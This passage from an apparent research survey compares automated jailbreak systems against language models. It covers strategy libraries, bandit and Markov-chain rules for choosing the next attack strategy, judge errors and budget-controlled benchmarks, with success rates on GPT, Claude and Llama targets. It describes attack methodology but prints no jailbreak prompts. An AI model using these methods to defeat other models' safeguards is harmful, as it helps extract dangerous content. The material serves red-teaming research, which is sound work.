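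The query averages are harder to interpret because they appear to cover only successful attacks, so a version that fails on all the difficult goals can look efficient. For example, the version with 50 entries has the lowest average, but its ASR is twenty points below that of the version with 25.

A second ablation removed the category tag, the question tag, or both. Without the category tag, ASR was 88% with an average of 5.31 queries. Without the question tag, ASR was 92% with an average of 6.30. Without either, ASR was still 92%, but the average rose from 4.65 queries to 9. The planner could therefore find a working strategy without knowing which goals the strategy had worked on before, but it needed about twice as many queries.

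### What later libraries keep

ASTRA keeps its failures as well as its successes. In *An Automated Framework for Strategy Discovery, Retrieval, and Evolution* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a judge scores each reply from 1 to 10, and a model then writes an entry for one of three tiers:

- A score of 10 makes the strategy **effective**, and the entry explains how to use it again.
- A score above 5 but below 10 makes it **promising**, and the entry suggests improvements.
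- A score of 5 or less makes it **ineffective**, and the entry explains the failure and what to avoid.

AutoDAN-Turbo can also tell the attacker to avoid a strategy, but only if that strategy once raised a score, whereas ASTRA can learn from a prompt that never worked.

ASTRA indexes entries by an embedding of the request. For a new goal, it retrieves up to three entries from each tier whose similarity to the new request is above 0.50. The attacker can therefore use past experience on its first attempt, which AutoDAN-Turbo's search by reply does not allow. The library starts empty and grows during the test, so later goals benefit from earlier ones. With ten queries per goal, ASTRA averaged 82.7% on HarmBench across nine targets, including 93.8% against GPT-4o and 36.0% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The next best method averaged 62.1%.

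GPT-4o was the judge both during the attack and in the final count. A mistaken score of 10 would therefore count as a success and also put a bad strategy in the effective tier.

Mastermind learns from whole conversations. In *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026), Li, He and colleagues first ran it against a practice target, Llama 3.3 70B, on 200 requests written by a language model. When a plan failed, the planner diagnosed the failure and tried a revised plan. When a conversation succeeded, a model called the distiller stored the approach, without its subject matter, as one or more short strategies.

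This produces many near-duplicates, so Mastermind groups entries with similar embeddings and has the distiller merge each group, repeating until the number of strategies settles. For a new goal, it starts its search from the combinations that worked on similar requests. None of the practice requests appeared in the test sets, which avoids the overlap in AutoDAN-Turbo's main test.

*PLAGUE* (2025) describes another multi-turn attack, which stores successful plans. Each entry has a name, a definition and the exact questions that led to success, indexed by an embedding of the goal. For a new goal, the system retrieves at most two plans with a similarity above 0.6 and shows them to the planner as examples. If it finds fewer than two, it adds one at random. The library starts with two strategies adapted from Crescendo.

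PLAGUE searches by goal because its run of AutoDAN-Turbo showed "minimal retrieval", from which the paper concludes that similar goals do not produce similar replies. That is plausible, but this version of AutoDAN-Turbo had only two learning passes and six attempts per goal, so the cause may have been a small library.

AutoRedTeamer stores attack methods in its library as working code. One agent searches for recent research papers on jailbreaking, scores them for novelty and reported performance, and implements the promising methods. It tests each method on part of HarmBench and reworks any that succeed less than 30% of the time. A method therefore has to work before it enters the library, unlike the strategies that AutoDAN-Turbo's summarizer guesses. The system also records how often each method and combination of methods succeeds, how many queries it takes and how often it has been used.

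| System | What an entry contains | How the system finds it | Control of size and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Strategy, example prompt, score gain | Similar reply from the target | Avoids duplicates when writing |
| RedAgent | Strategy or successful attempt, with tags | Planner reads the whole memory | Maximum number of entries |
| ASTRA | Strategy with advice, in one of three tiers | Similar request | Score decides the tier |
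| Mastermind | Strategy distilled from a successful conversation | Combinations that worked on similar requests | Merges similar entries |
| PLAGUE | Successful plan with its questions | Similar request | Admits only successes |
| AutoRedTeamer | Attack method, success rate and cost | Past performance and the test case | Tests methods before admission |

Taking strategies from papers greatly reduces the queries needed for preparation. Zhou and colleagues report 82 preparatory queries for AutoRedTeamer, compared with 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo. The lower figure excludes the work of the researchers who discovered the published methods, many of whom will have sent thousands of queries. But it is the relevant figure for a tester, who can use those methods without repeating that work.

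AutoRedTeamer scored 82% against Llama 3.1 70B and 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while AutoDAN-Turbo scored 67% and 2%. The two tied at 96% on Mixtral 8x7B. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo led 76% to 69% and used fewer queries per goal, although Zhou and colleagues describe AutoRedTeamer as better and more efficient on every model. The gap on Claude suggests that a library with many kinds of attack can help when the strategies one model invents are not enough.

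### Results with and without a library

Comparing complete systems cannot isolate a library's effect, because the systems also differ in their attackers, instructions and budgets. Four of the studies also include tests of their own system with the library switched off.

| System | Target | Without library | With library |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedAgent | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 92% with 25 entries, 72% with 50 |
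| ASTRA | Average of five models | 48.5% | 71.9% |
| Mastermind | GPT-5 | 56% or about 36% | 66% |
| PLAGUE | o3 | 58.2% | 66.2% |
| PLAGUE | Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.0% | 31.8% |

A library helped in every case, but by anything from one point to 32.

ASTRA's result is the most informative because it covers five targets and 400 goals. Removing the effective tier lowered the average ASR from 71.9% to 58.6%, while removing the ineffective tier lowered it to 65.4% and removing the promising tier lowered it to 65.3%. Recording failures therefore helps, but only about half as much as recording complete successes.

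Even without its library, ASTRA scored more than twice as high as PAIR, which averaged 22.7% on the same five targets with the same limit of ten queries. The library added 23.4 points, about half of ASTRA's full lead over PAIR. The other 25.8 points came from other parts of the system, such as the attacker model, its instructions or its memory of earlier attempts at the same goal.

Mastermind's two scores without a library come from different ablations. In one, Li and colleagues added components one at a time on 50 goals. The model that writes the messages scored 30% alone, 46% with a planner and 56% with a controller that checks each reply. The final step, to 66%, added both the library and the search over combinations of strategies, so the library may not account for all ten points. In the other ablation, they varied the size of the library and scored about 36% without one. They do not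 explain the 20-point gap between the two versions that lacked a library. The library accounted for five extra successes if 56% is the fair baseline, or about fifteen if 36% is.

PLAGUE's headline figures, 81.4% on o3 and 67.3% on Opus 4.1, are average StrongREJECT scores, while the table above shows the share of goals achieved. By the table's measure, retrieval added 8.0 points on o3 but only 0.8 on Opus 4.1, which is less than two goals out of 200. Letting the attack backtrack had added 10.6 points on Opus 4.1. By StrongREJECT score, retrieval added similar amounts on both models, 4.1 points on o3 and 3.4 on Opus 4.1, so it may have improved the answers from Opus more than it increased the number of goals achieved.

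AutoDAN-Turbo's main results compare it with other methods, not with a version of itself that has no library. With a small budget, its advantage over simpler attacks is often slight. In Tan and colleagues' ten-query comparison, it was less than a point ahead of PAIR on the open models. In PLAGUE's comparison, which allowed six calls to the target, AutoDAN-Turbo beat Crescendo on DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B but lost on o1, o3 and Opus 4.1. On Opus 4.1, it succeeded on 13.9% of goals and Crescendo on 35.2%. Crescendo has no library, but it can hold a conversation, while AutoDAN-Turbo has to succeed with a single message.

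### General prompts or knowledge of the target

A strategy library might help because it contains knowledge about a particular target, such as which kinds of framing tend to work on it, or because it contains prompts that would work on most models. If the knowledge is specific to one target, the library should lose much of its value on a new one and regain it after further learning there, whereas moving a general library should make little difference.

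Liu, Li and colleagues provide the best evidence. They built a library of 21 strategies with Llama 2 7B, then used it with other attackers and targets, first keeping the library frozen and then allowing further learning. The table compares the results for Llama 3 70B as attacker with that attacker's main results, which used a library of 56 strategies.

| Target | 21 strategies, frozen | After further learning | 56 strategies |
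|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.4% | 34.5% | 34.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.9% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 41.2% | 44.4% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.0% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.8% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.3% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 64.4% | 65.9% | 64.0% |
| Average | 49.7% | 51.6% | 53.3% |

The borrowed library did almost as well as the larger one. Further learning on the new targets added only 1.9 points on average, and at most 4.9 points for any combination of attacker and target. When Llama 2 7B remained the attacker, it found no new strategies against any of the seven targets. These results suggest that the prompts generalize across targets.

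The choice of attacker mattered much more. With the same frozen library, Llama 2 7B averaged 37.5% and Llama 3 70B averaged 49.7%. But the experiment includes no result for Llama 3 70B with an empty library, so a capable attacker might have done nearly as well without borrowed strategies. If so, the small difference between the libraries would show only that neither was important.

Mastermind's results are similar. It developed all its strategies by practicing on Llama 3.3 70B. It later succeeded on 92% of HarmBench goals against that model, and on slightly more against DeepSeek V3 (94%) and Qwen 2.5 72B (95%). Against GPT-5 it succeeded on 60%, compared with 44% for X-Teaming. Here too, the model that used the library made a large difference. Mastermind succeeded on about 65% of goals against GPT-5 with DeepSeek V3 as planner, but on only about 30% with Llama 3.3 70B. The strategies also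 worked best when the same model wrote the messages in practice and in the test. A library may therefore partly reflect what its own attacker is good at.

ASTRA's transfer test also changed the attacker rather than the target. Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave a library built with GLM-4.5 to four other attackers, which averaged between 55% and 67% on five targets, compared with 71.9% for GLM-4.5. All four did better than GLM-4.5 did without a library, including the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which averaged 65.0%. This suggests that written strategies can make up for a weaker attacker, though the study did not test the four without the library.

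Some evidence points to differences between targets. One strategy was the most common in RedAgent's successful attacks on most of the models, and it accounted for 58.7% of the successes against GPT-4, but the less common strategies varied from model to model. These are counts of successes, not success rates, so they also depend on how often each strategy was used. A planner that prefers strategies with a good record will more often use one that succeeded early, which raises that strategy's count.

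RedAgent could not have made much use of the differences anyway, because its tags contain no information about the target model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding each model's known weaknesses. AutoDAN-Turbo, ASTRA and PLAGUE also search their libraries without considering which model an entry came from. If a library were built from attacks on several models, these searches would not distinguish a strategy that works on only one of them from a strategy that works on all.

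Libraries may also store knowledge about the goal. PLAGUE found that similar goals, such as two requests for persuasive articles that misrepresent historical events, tend to have similar plans. A plan that succeeds on one needs little change to fit the other. ASTRA could benefit from this because it learns during the test, so an early success on HarmBench can become the example for a related goal later. A frozen ASTRA library lost little effectiveness when applied to 50 goals from AdvBench, but those goals may cover similar subjects to HarmBench's.

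Removing both tags in RedAgent's ablation doubled the queries but left ASR unchanged, which suggests that matching by goal mostly saves time. A more direct test would compare retrieved entries with random entries from the same library. PLAGUE adds a random plan when it finds fewer than two good matches, so some of its eight-point gain on o3 may come from seeing any successful plan, even one unrelated to the goal.

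## How the next strategy is chosen

A strategy library records what has worked before, but the attacker still has to decide what to try next. If it always picks the strategy with the best record, it may miss a better one that it has hardly tested, but if it keeps trying unfamiliar strategies, it uses up its query budget on attempts that mostly fail. AutoDAN-Turbo favors past success by retrieving the strategies with the largest recorded gains, regardless of how often each has been tested.

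### The bandit problem

This tension between exploration and exploitation is known as the *multi-armed bandit problem*, after the slot machines called "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of these machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out. Every pull costs money and reveals a little about that machine only. In jailbreak testing, each strategy is a machine, each attempt is a pull, and the judge's verdict is the payout.

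The simplest policy is round-robin, which gives every strategy an equal number of attempts. Epsilon-greedy usually picks the strategy with the highest success rate so far, but with a small probability, ε, it picks one at random. The random choice doesn't depend on past results, so a strategy that has failed 50 times is as likely to be chosen as one that has failed twice.

An upper-confidence rule directs exploration to the strategies with the least evidence. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each strategy's success rate:

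score = mean + √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of attempts with all strategies and n is the number with this one. Suppose an attacker has made 26 attempts with three strategies.

| Strategy | Record | Mean | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 successes in 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 successes in 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| C | 0 successes in 2 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The attacker tries B next. C has failed both times, but it ranks above A because two failures are weak evidence and 20 attempts have already shown roughly how good A is. If B fails, its score drops to 1.21 and the attacker tries C.

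Most versions multiply the bonus by a constant, c, which controls how much of the budget goes to exploration. With c = 2, strategy C scores 2.55 and strategy B scores 2.30, so the attacker would try C first.

Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, explores through random draws instead. It keeps a probability distribution over each strategy's true success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the strategy with the highest draw. After s successes and f failures, the usual distribution is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), which narrows as evidence accumulates. In the example, the draw for C exceeds 0.5 about 12.5% of the time and the draw for A only 3.9% of the time, although A has the better record.

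### RedTWIZ in Amazon's tournament

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used an upper-confidence rule in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a 2025 tournament between university teams. Attacking teams held five-turn conversations with coding assistants that other teams had hardened, and tried to get malicious code or explanations of how to carry out a cyberattack. RedTWIZ's success rates are the share of conversations that succeeded, not the share of goals achieved. This measure suits a bandit method, which tries to get as many successes as possible from a fixed number of attempts.

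Before the tournament, Horal and colleagues compared four planners in simulation. Each run had 200 round-robin conversations to gather evidence, then 200 in which the planner chose among seven strategies.

| Target | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | Upper confidence (c = 2) | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
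| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

The three adaptive planners gained little on Llama and Nova Pro, where most strategies worked well and a poor choice made little difference. They appear to have gained far more on Claude, but the round-robin baseline there is suspiciously low. When Horal and colleagues tested the strategies separately on Claude, each succeeded at least 31.5% of the time, and the average was roughly 44%. Round-robin uses the strategies equally often, so it should have scored close to that average, as it did on the other two targets. Its low score may therefore account for about 15 of the 41.5 points by which Thompson sampling beat it on Claude.

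The team chose the upper-confidence planner because it spread its attempts more widely across strategies. Against Llama, epsilon-greedy used one strategy in 147 of its 200 conversations and Thompson sampling did so in 121, compared with 57 for the upper-confidence planner. The wider spread did not clearly reduce success, and a developer can see more of the target's weaknesses from it.

In the second tournament, each of five anonymous defenders received 200 conversations. The table shows how many conversations used each strategy, with the success rate under Amazon's rules in parentheses.

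| Defender | Escalation from ordinary coding requests | Code translation | Code completion | Red-DAT | Three others | All strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 (25.2%) | 69 (43.5%) | 2 (0%) | 0 | 18 | 30% |
| 2 | 32 (21.8%) | 74 (16.2%) | 42 (28.6%) | 49 (28.5%) | 3 | 23.5% |
| 3 | 42 (16.7%) | 127 (63%) | 31 (25.8%) | 0 | 0 | 47.5% |
| 4 | 37 (54%) | 73 (76.7%) | 37 (54%) | 48 (66.7%) | 5 | 66% |
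| 5 | 74 (12.2%) | 45 (20%) | 69 (17.4%) | 12 (8.3%) | 0 | 15.5% |

Red-DAT, in which a small trained network steers the attacker model, got no attempts against two defenders because it had done badly in the early stages. It succeeded in 28.5% and 8.3% of conversations with two others, and in 66.7% with Defender 4. The last figure is only average, since attacks succeeded in 66% of all conversations with Defender 4, and code translation did better. Horal and colleagues nevertheless present it as evidence that the planner can find the one target that a strategy suits. Red-DAT's best result relative to other strategies was against Defender 2, where it tied for first place.

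The planner also allocated conversations less successfully than the paper suggests. Its most-used strategy was the most successful against Defenders 3 and 4, but not against the other three. Against Defender 1, it gave 111 conversations to a strategy that worked 25.2% of the time and only 69 to one that worked 43.5% of the time. This may be because the planner learned from the team's own judges, while the table's success rates follow Amazon's annotation rules.

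For the third tournament, Horal and colleagues added another planner that chose among ten categories of malicious request, such as ransomware or phishing, separately for each of five strategies. A 200-conversation simulation allowed fewer than four attempts at each of the 50 combinations. With so few attempts, an upper-confidence rule's uncertainty bonus outweighed the differences in success, so the rule tried the categories almost equally. It scored 85%, compared with 84% for round-robin and 87.5% for epsilon-greedy, which the team adopted. These gaps are only a few conversations, but an upper-confidence rule needs many attempts per option.

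### Reusing, mutating and inventing in MemoAttack

A bandit normally has a fixed set of options, whereas an attacker that writes its own strategies can keep adding more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, describe MemoAttack, which decides when to add a strategy as well as which one to use. It searches a tree of prompts, as TAP does, and for each new prompt it chooses one of three actions:

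- **Reuse** an entry from the library.
- **Mutate** an entry by adapting it into a new one.
- **Invent** an entry from nothing.

The framework chooses at random among three options, which start with probabilities of about 37%, 32% and 31%. These probabilities shift if scores are low, progress has stalled, or the library has few usable entries.

To rank the entries, MemoAttack uses *contextual* Thompson sampling, which takes the current situation into account as well as each entry's record. It makes two draws per entry, one for the chance of progress, p, and one for the chance of complete success, s:

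base score = 0.55p + 0.45s.

An entry that often gets past a refusal but rarely finishes the job might get draws of 0.6 and 0.1, for a score of 0.375. Another that seldom helps early but often completes an attack might get 0.3 and 0.5, for a score of 0.39. These scores are close enough that context can decide between them. The system raises an entry's score for similarity to the goal, recent success and newness, and lowers it if the attacker has just used the entry or relies on it too heavily.

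The attacker model receives a short list of the top entries and reports which of them it used, and only those entries get credit for the result. Each entry is in one of four states:

- **Candidate:** a new entry on probation. It needs evidence of success or progress for promotion, and cannot yet be the parent of a mutation.
- **Active:** part of the regular pool.
- **Retired:** an entry whose results have declined. The system still tests it occasionally and can reactivate it.
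- **Eliminated:** no longer available, and first in line for deletion when the library is full.

A mutated entry inherits a small, capped share of its parent's record for ranking. Promotion and retirement depend only on the entry's own results, so a weak variant is not kept because its parent did well.

MemoAttack achieved 95.3% of 150 AdvBench goals against Kimi K2.5, 96.7% against MiniMax M2.1 and 93.3% against Qwen3.5. For each model, the best of three rival methods (TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and a graph-based relative of TAP) achieved 84.7%, 86.7% and 81.3%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues then tested MemoAttack on Qwen3.5 with one component removed at a time.

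| Version | ASR | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.3% | 12.1 |
| No mutating or inventing | 86.0% | 19.5 |
| No promotion, retirement or elimination | 82.0% | 21.2 |
| Random choice of entries | 78.7% | 26.0 |
| No memory | 72.0% | 25.4 |

This study gives the clearest evidence among studies of selection rules that how a strategy is chosen matters. Picking from memory at random scored only 6.7 points higher than having no memory, and did not reduce the number of attempts. Picking by track record and context added another 14.7 points and halved the attempts. But random choice is a weak baseline, and the ablation removed the sampling and the contextual adjustments together. A much simpler rule, such as picking the entry with the highest success rate, might have recovered most of the gain.

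The version that could create entries but not retire them did slightly worse than the version that could not create any. The difference is only six goals out of 150, but RedAgent's results also suggested that a larger library can hurt performance.

MemoAttack's logs show that it makes most of its choices on little evidence. Over 232 goals, the attacker used 534 of 730 entries only once. The system promoted 80 candidates and rejected 354. One early strategy and its descendants produced 169 (57%) of the 294 successes that the system credited to entries. The statistics may therefore help mainly by identifying one productive family and removing the rest, a simpler job than ranking hundreds of strategies.

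### When the order of strategies matters

A standard bandit algorithm looks for the strategy with the highest average success rate. This is the right aim when every success counts, as in Amazon's tournament, but a benchmark attack needs only one success per goal. After a failure, it is more useful to look for a strategy that works on the goals where the last one failed.

Suppose strategy A works on 60 of 100 goals. Strategy B works on 40, including 30 on which A fails. Strategy C works on 50, but A works on all of those too. An attacker that knew only the overall success rates would try C after A fails, which would never help. B would succeed on 30 of the 40 goals on which A fails.

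*MAJIC* (Qi, Shao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) models the attack as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current one. It builds a table in which the entry in row A and column B is the probability of choosing strategy B after strategy A has failed.

To fill in the table, the system first attacks a stand-in target, Llama 3 8B, with 50 requests. When a strategy fails, an attacker model rewrites the failed prompt using each of the other strategies. The system records how often each rewrite succeeds and converts these success rates into probabilities. This preparation sends nothing to the real target, but it assumes that the stand-in and the real target have similar weaknesses.

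During the attack, the system changes the entry it has just used in the manner of Q-learning, a method for choosing actions that also affect later choices:

new entry = old entry + α × (reward + γ × best entry in the next row − old entry).

Here α sets how much the entry changes, and γ sets how much possible later steps count. Suppose the entry for A followed by B is 0.40, the highest entry in B's row is 0.50, α is 0.1, γ is 0.5, and a success gives a reward of 1. If B succeeds, the entry rises to 0.485. If B fails with a reward of 0, the entry falls only to 0.385, because B may still lead to a good third step. The changed row no longer adds up to 1, so the system has to rescale it before using its entries as probabilities.

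Against GPT-4o, MAJIC succeeded on 95.7% of HarmBench goals with an average of 13.1 queries. A version that applied the same strategies in a fixed order succeeded on 68.5% with 31.6 queries, and a version that chose at random succeeded on 65.2% with 33.4. The 27-point gain over a fixed order does not show that order matters, because the full system also uses information about which strategies generally work, both from the stand-in target and from its own results. An ordinary bandit could use the same information, but Qi and colleagues did not test one.

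### Learning over a tree of strategies

With many strategies and few attempts, it also helps to learn about similar strategies from each result. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) arranges 164 strategies in a tree, with 11 broad families at the top and particular tactics at the ends of the branches. The system starts at the root and chooses a branch at each level until it reaches a tactic. A success raises the chance of choosing both that tactic and its family, so related tactics also become more likely to be chosen.

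TRAP uses a *gradient bandit*, which learns a preference for each branch instead of estimating its success rate. A formula called softmax turns the preferences into probabilities. If the attacker chooses a branch that had probability π, its preference changes by

α × (reward − baseline) × (1 − π),

where the baseline is a running average of past rewards. The preferences for the other branches move in the opposite direction. With two equally likely branches, α = 0.1 and a reward 1 above the baseline, the chosen branch gains 0.05 and the other loses 0.05, so the probability of choosing the first rises from 50% to 52.5%. The tactic gets full credit for the reward. The branch above it gets 85%, and each higher branch gets 85% of the credit below it.

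The policy's strategy preferences persist from one goal to the next, but the policy doesn't take the goal as input. It learns which strategies tend to work against the target, regardless of the request. A separate module writes the prompt, often using a similar prompt that worked before.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared the tree with a flat policy that chose directly among the same 36 tactics. On 52 goals, the tree had more successes against five of the six models on which any attack succeeded, but the margin was one goal on four of those models and four goals on the fifth. On the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had two fewer. Its net gain was six successes in 312 pairings of goal and target. That advantage could easily be chance, because the full system's success rate varied between 43.3% and 53.3% when they ran it three times on 30 goals with GPT-4o mini as the target.

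The study also did not test a version that picks tactics at random, so it does not show whether learning helps at all. The strategy rankings give some reason to learn separately for each target, since obfuscation ranked first of the eight most-used families against DeepSeek V3.2 and last against Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the system chose which families to try and when, so the rankings come from uneven samples.

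### When the judge is wrong

Bandit methods treat the judge's verdict as the true result. If the judge makes the same kinds of errors with every strategy, the planner learns more slowly but should still rank the strategies correctly. Errors that depend on the strategy are a more serious problem.

Suppose strategy A really works 40% of the time and B 30%. The judge recognizes 75% of real successes with either one. It wrongly accepts 10% of A's failures but 30% of B's, perhaps because B tends to produce long, evasive answers that look compliant. The recorded success rates are then

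A: 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 36%

B: 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 43.5%.

The planner will prefer B, and more attempts will only make it more confident. Exploring widely does not prevent this, because the extra evidence has the same bias.

RedTWIZ chose its judges to limit false successes, because these would send the planner toward the wrong strategies. One candidate judge for malicious code recognized 98.8% of the malicious replies, but only 62.5% of the replies it flagged were malicious. RedTWIZ instead used a judge that recognized just 75% of the malicious replies but was right about 88.2% of those it flagged.

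TRAP's evaluator checks the form of the attack prompt as well as the target's reply. It can give a low score to prompts that reverse the text of a request even when the reply is substantive, a bias that its designers describe. The policy will tend to abandon such strategies whether or not they work.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh also compared nine automated judges with the majority vote of three human annotators. The annotators counted 45.8% of the replies as jailbreaks, TRAP's evaluator 32.5%, and a keyword rule 79.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a judge recognizes real jailbreaks and how often it recognizes failures. On this measure, TRAP's evaluator scored 0.74, while HarmBench's classifier and GPT-5.2 both scored about 0.92. When other judges rescored attacks on two targets, TRAP no longer always came first. This may be partly because TRAP's policy learns from one evaluator's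 scores and so favors whatever that evaluator rewards.

MemoAttack's evaluator did better in a blind review by three outside experts. Its scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were within one point of the experts' average for 92 of 100 replies, and its errors were usually on the low side. The review gives good evidence about the scores that guide the search. But MemoAttack counts only a 10 as a success, and the sample included ten replies for each score, so only ten cases bear directly on the final success rate.

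### When the target changes

The basic rules also assume that each strategy's chance of success stays the same, but it can change when developers update their models, often in response to the attacks that have worked best. If strategy A has succeeded 60 times in 100 attempts and the developer then blocks it completely, 20 more failures reduce its average only to 50%. An average that moves a tenth of the way toward each new result would fall from 60% to about 7% after the same 20 failures. The second average is noisier while the target model stays the same, so the right choice depends on how often the target changes.

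MAJIC periodically moves its whole table slightly toward equal probabilities, so that no strategy disappears for good. MemoAttack can retire an entry and bring it back. Both are sensible precautions, but neither study changed the target during a test. The measured improvement from MemoAttack's retirement rules therefore comes from removing weak entries, not from adapting to new defenses.

Amazon's tournaments did have targets that changed between rounds. RedTWIZ's overall success rate rose from 27.8% in the first tournament, where it had four strategies and no planner, to 34.9% in the second, where it had seven strategies and a planner. It fell to 12.3% in the third. The team had refined its strategies and added the planner for categories by then, but the defenders had also improved. The planner could learn which strategies still worked, but better selection cannot help much if none of them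 works well.

### A formula or a model reading its notes

In RedAgent and several other systems, a planner model reads the record of past attempts and decides what to do next, without a selection formula. The planner can detect that the last refusal cited one particular feature of the prompt, and it can guess from a new strategy's description how well it will perform. A bandit can't estimate a strategy's performance until it has some results. But a language model may give too much weight to a vivid success or keep returning to a familiar idea, and its choices are harder to check.

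MemoAttack combines the two approaches. Its formula produces a short list of strategies, and the attacker model chooses from it. The ablation compares the formula with random choice, so it doesn't show whether the model could have chosen well from the whole library.

*SRTJ* makes the comparison directly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SRTJ*, turn successful attacks into short rules, with labels for the strategy, format, tone and constraints that each one uses. For a new goal, the system selects rules as follows:

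1. It gives each rule a score based on an upper-confidence formula, with extra credit for relevance to the goal and for having few previous uses.
2. A constraint solver, a program that searches for combinations satisfying a set of logical conditions, picks a small set of rules. It avoids conflicts first, then looks for high scores, and then prefers compact sets.
3. A language model writes a prompt that follows the chosen rules.
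4. If the prompt fails, the system bans that exact combination for the rest of the goal. It can still use the same rules in other combinations.

Banning a combination after one failure keeps the attacker from repeating it, but models do not always give the same answer, and even repeated sampling from one fixed strategy can eventually succeed. The system will therefore sometimes discard a combination that would have worked on another try.

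SRTJ succeeded on 90.5% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and 75.0% against Llama 3 8B. In a later test against GPT-5-chat, it scored 96.5%, while ActorBreaker scored 7.0%. To test the selection method, Li and colleagues replaced the solver with a language model that chose and combined rules from the same memory. Success against Llama 3 8B fell noticeably, but less than when they replaced the organized memory with a plain store of successful prompts.

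This favors the formal method, but it is one comparison on one older target. Removing the solver also removed the ban on failed combinations, which a planner model could apply just as well if it had a list of them. The size of the solver's advantage could also depend on when the comparison took place, because the full system's success rate against Llama 3 8B was 58.0%, 54.0%, 55.0%, 71.5% and 75.0% over five rounds of building up rules.

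None of the other four systems has been compared with a planner model that reads the same records. RedTWIZ's planners were compared with round-robin, MAJIC's table with fixed and random orders, and TRAP's tree with a flat bandit. A fairer test would give a current model the same library, each strategy's success and failure counts, and the same number of attempts. The model might well match a formula when choosing among a few dozen clearly described strategies. The formula's advantage should be greatest with hundreds of similar entries, which are easier to tell apart by their counts than by their descriptions.

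## What the extra machinery adds when budgets and judges are equal

MemoAttack and SRTJ both did better with their selection rules than without them. That doesn't settle whether a whole attacker team beats a single attacker. The case for teams rests on four claims:

- Teams succeed on more goals than single attackers do.
- They still do so when both send the same number of messages and the same judge scores the replies.
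- The gain comes from the roles, the memory or the selection rule, and not from a stronger attacker model.
- The gain carries over to other targets.

Many published results show that multi-agent frameworks score higher. There is much weaker evidence that memory, reflection or strategy selection causes the gain, because the systems being compared usually differ in budget, judge and attacker model all at once.

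### How MT-JailBench equalizes the conditions

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues released MT-JailBench to compare multi-turn attacks under fixed conditions. It rebuilds each attack from five modules, so an experimenter can swap one without changing the others. The table shows the modules for Crescendo, which uses a single attacker, and X-Teaming, which uses a team.

| Module | Job | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
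|---|---|---|---|
| Attack strategy | Sets the overall approach | One fixed approach, with worked examples | A pool of personas, contexts and plans |
| Prompt generation | Writes the next message | Uses the conversation so far | Uses the plan and the conversation so far |
| Evaluation function | Scores the reply | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Prompt refinement | Rewrites a failed message | The attacker rewrites it in light of the reply | TextGrad criticizes and revises it |
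| Flow control | Advances, retries, restarts or stops | Retries after a score of 1 | Retries unless the score beats the best so far; restarts with a new plan |

The other three attacks, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker, generate all their messages before the conversation starts and revise a message only if it fails. Crescendo and X-Teaming instead generate each message based on the last reply.

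All five attacks pursued the same 159 HarmBench goals. Qwen2.5-32B wrote and revised the messages for every attack, and GPT-4o was the judge, so the differences between the attacks can't be due to a stronger writer. This setup may have put X-Teaming at a disadvantage, since GPT-4o wrote the plans in the original system and Qwen may have written them here.

### The same attacks with fewer messages

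Zhang and colleagues ran each attack with two budgets. The generous one allowed 50 messages per goal and used roughly the settings from the original papers, which gave X-Teaming ten strategies. The tight one allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts, so X-Teaming had one strategy. Both allowed conversations of up to five turns.

With the tight budget, X-Teaming's success rate fell by 16 to 31 percentage points, depending on the target. ActorBreaker, which normally switches to a new chain of questions after a failure, lost 20 to 36 points. Crescendo's success rate changed by −3 to +5 points, and Foot-in-the-Door's fell by at most 7.5 points.

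X-Teaming may have lost because it had fewer messages or because it had fewer strategies. A later experiment in the same study helps separate these causes, because it allowed 20 messages but still only one strategy and no restarts. The same five-point judge scored all the results below.

| Target | Crescendo, 10 messages | Crescendo, 20 | Crescendo, 50 | X-Teaming, 10 messages | X-Teaming, 20 | X-Teaming, 50 |
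|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 78.6% | 74.2% | 71.7% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 25.2% | 24.1% | 31.8% | 32.7% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 68.6% | 72.3% | 69.2% | 74.2% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.9% | 57.9% | 61.0% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 76.6% |

Ten more messages recovered 10 of the 16 points that X-Teaming had lost on GPT-4o, but only 1 of 25 on GPT-5, and 5 of 21 and 2.5 of 31 on the two Llama models. On those last three targets, most of the loss evidently occurred because the tight budget prevented X-Teaming from starting again with a new strategy, which is the planner's main contribution, and took away the messages that each new start requires.

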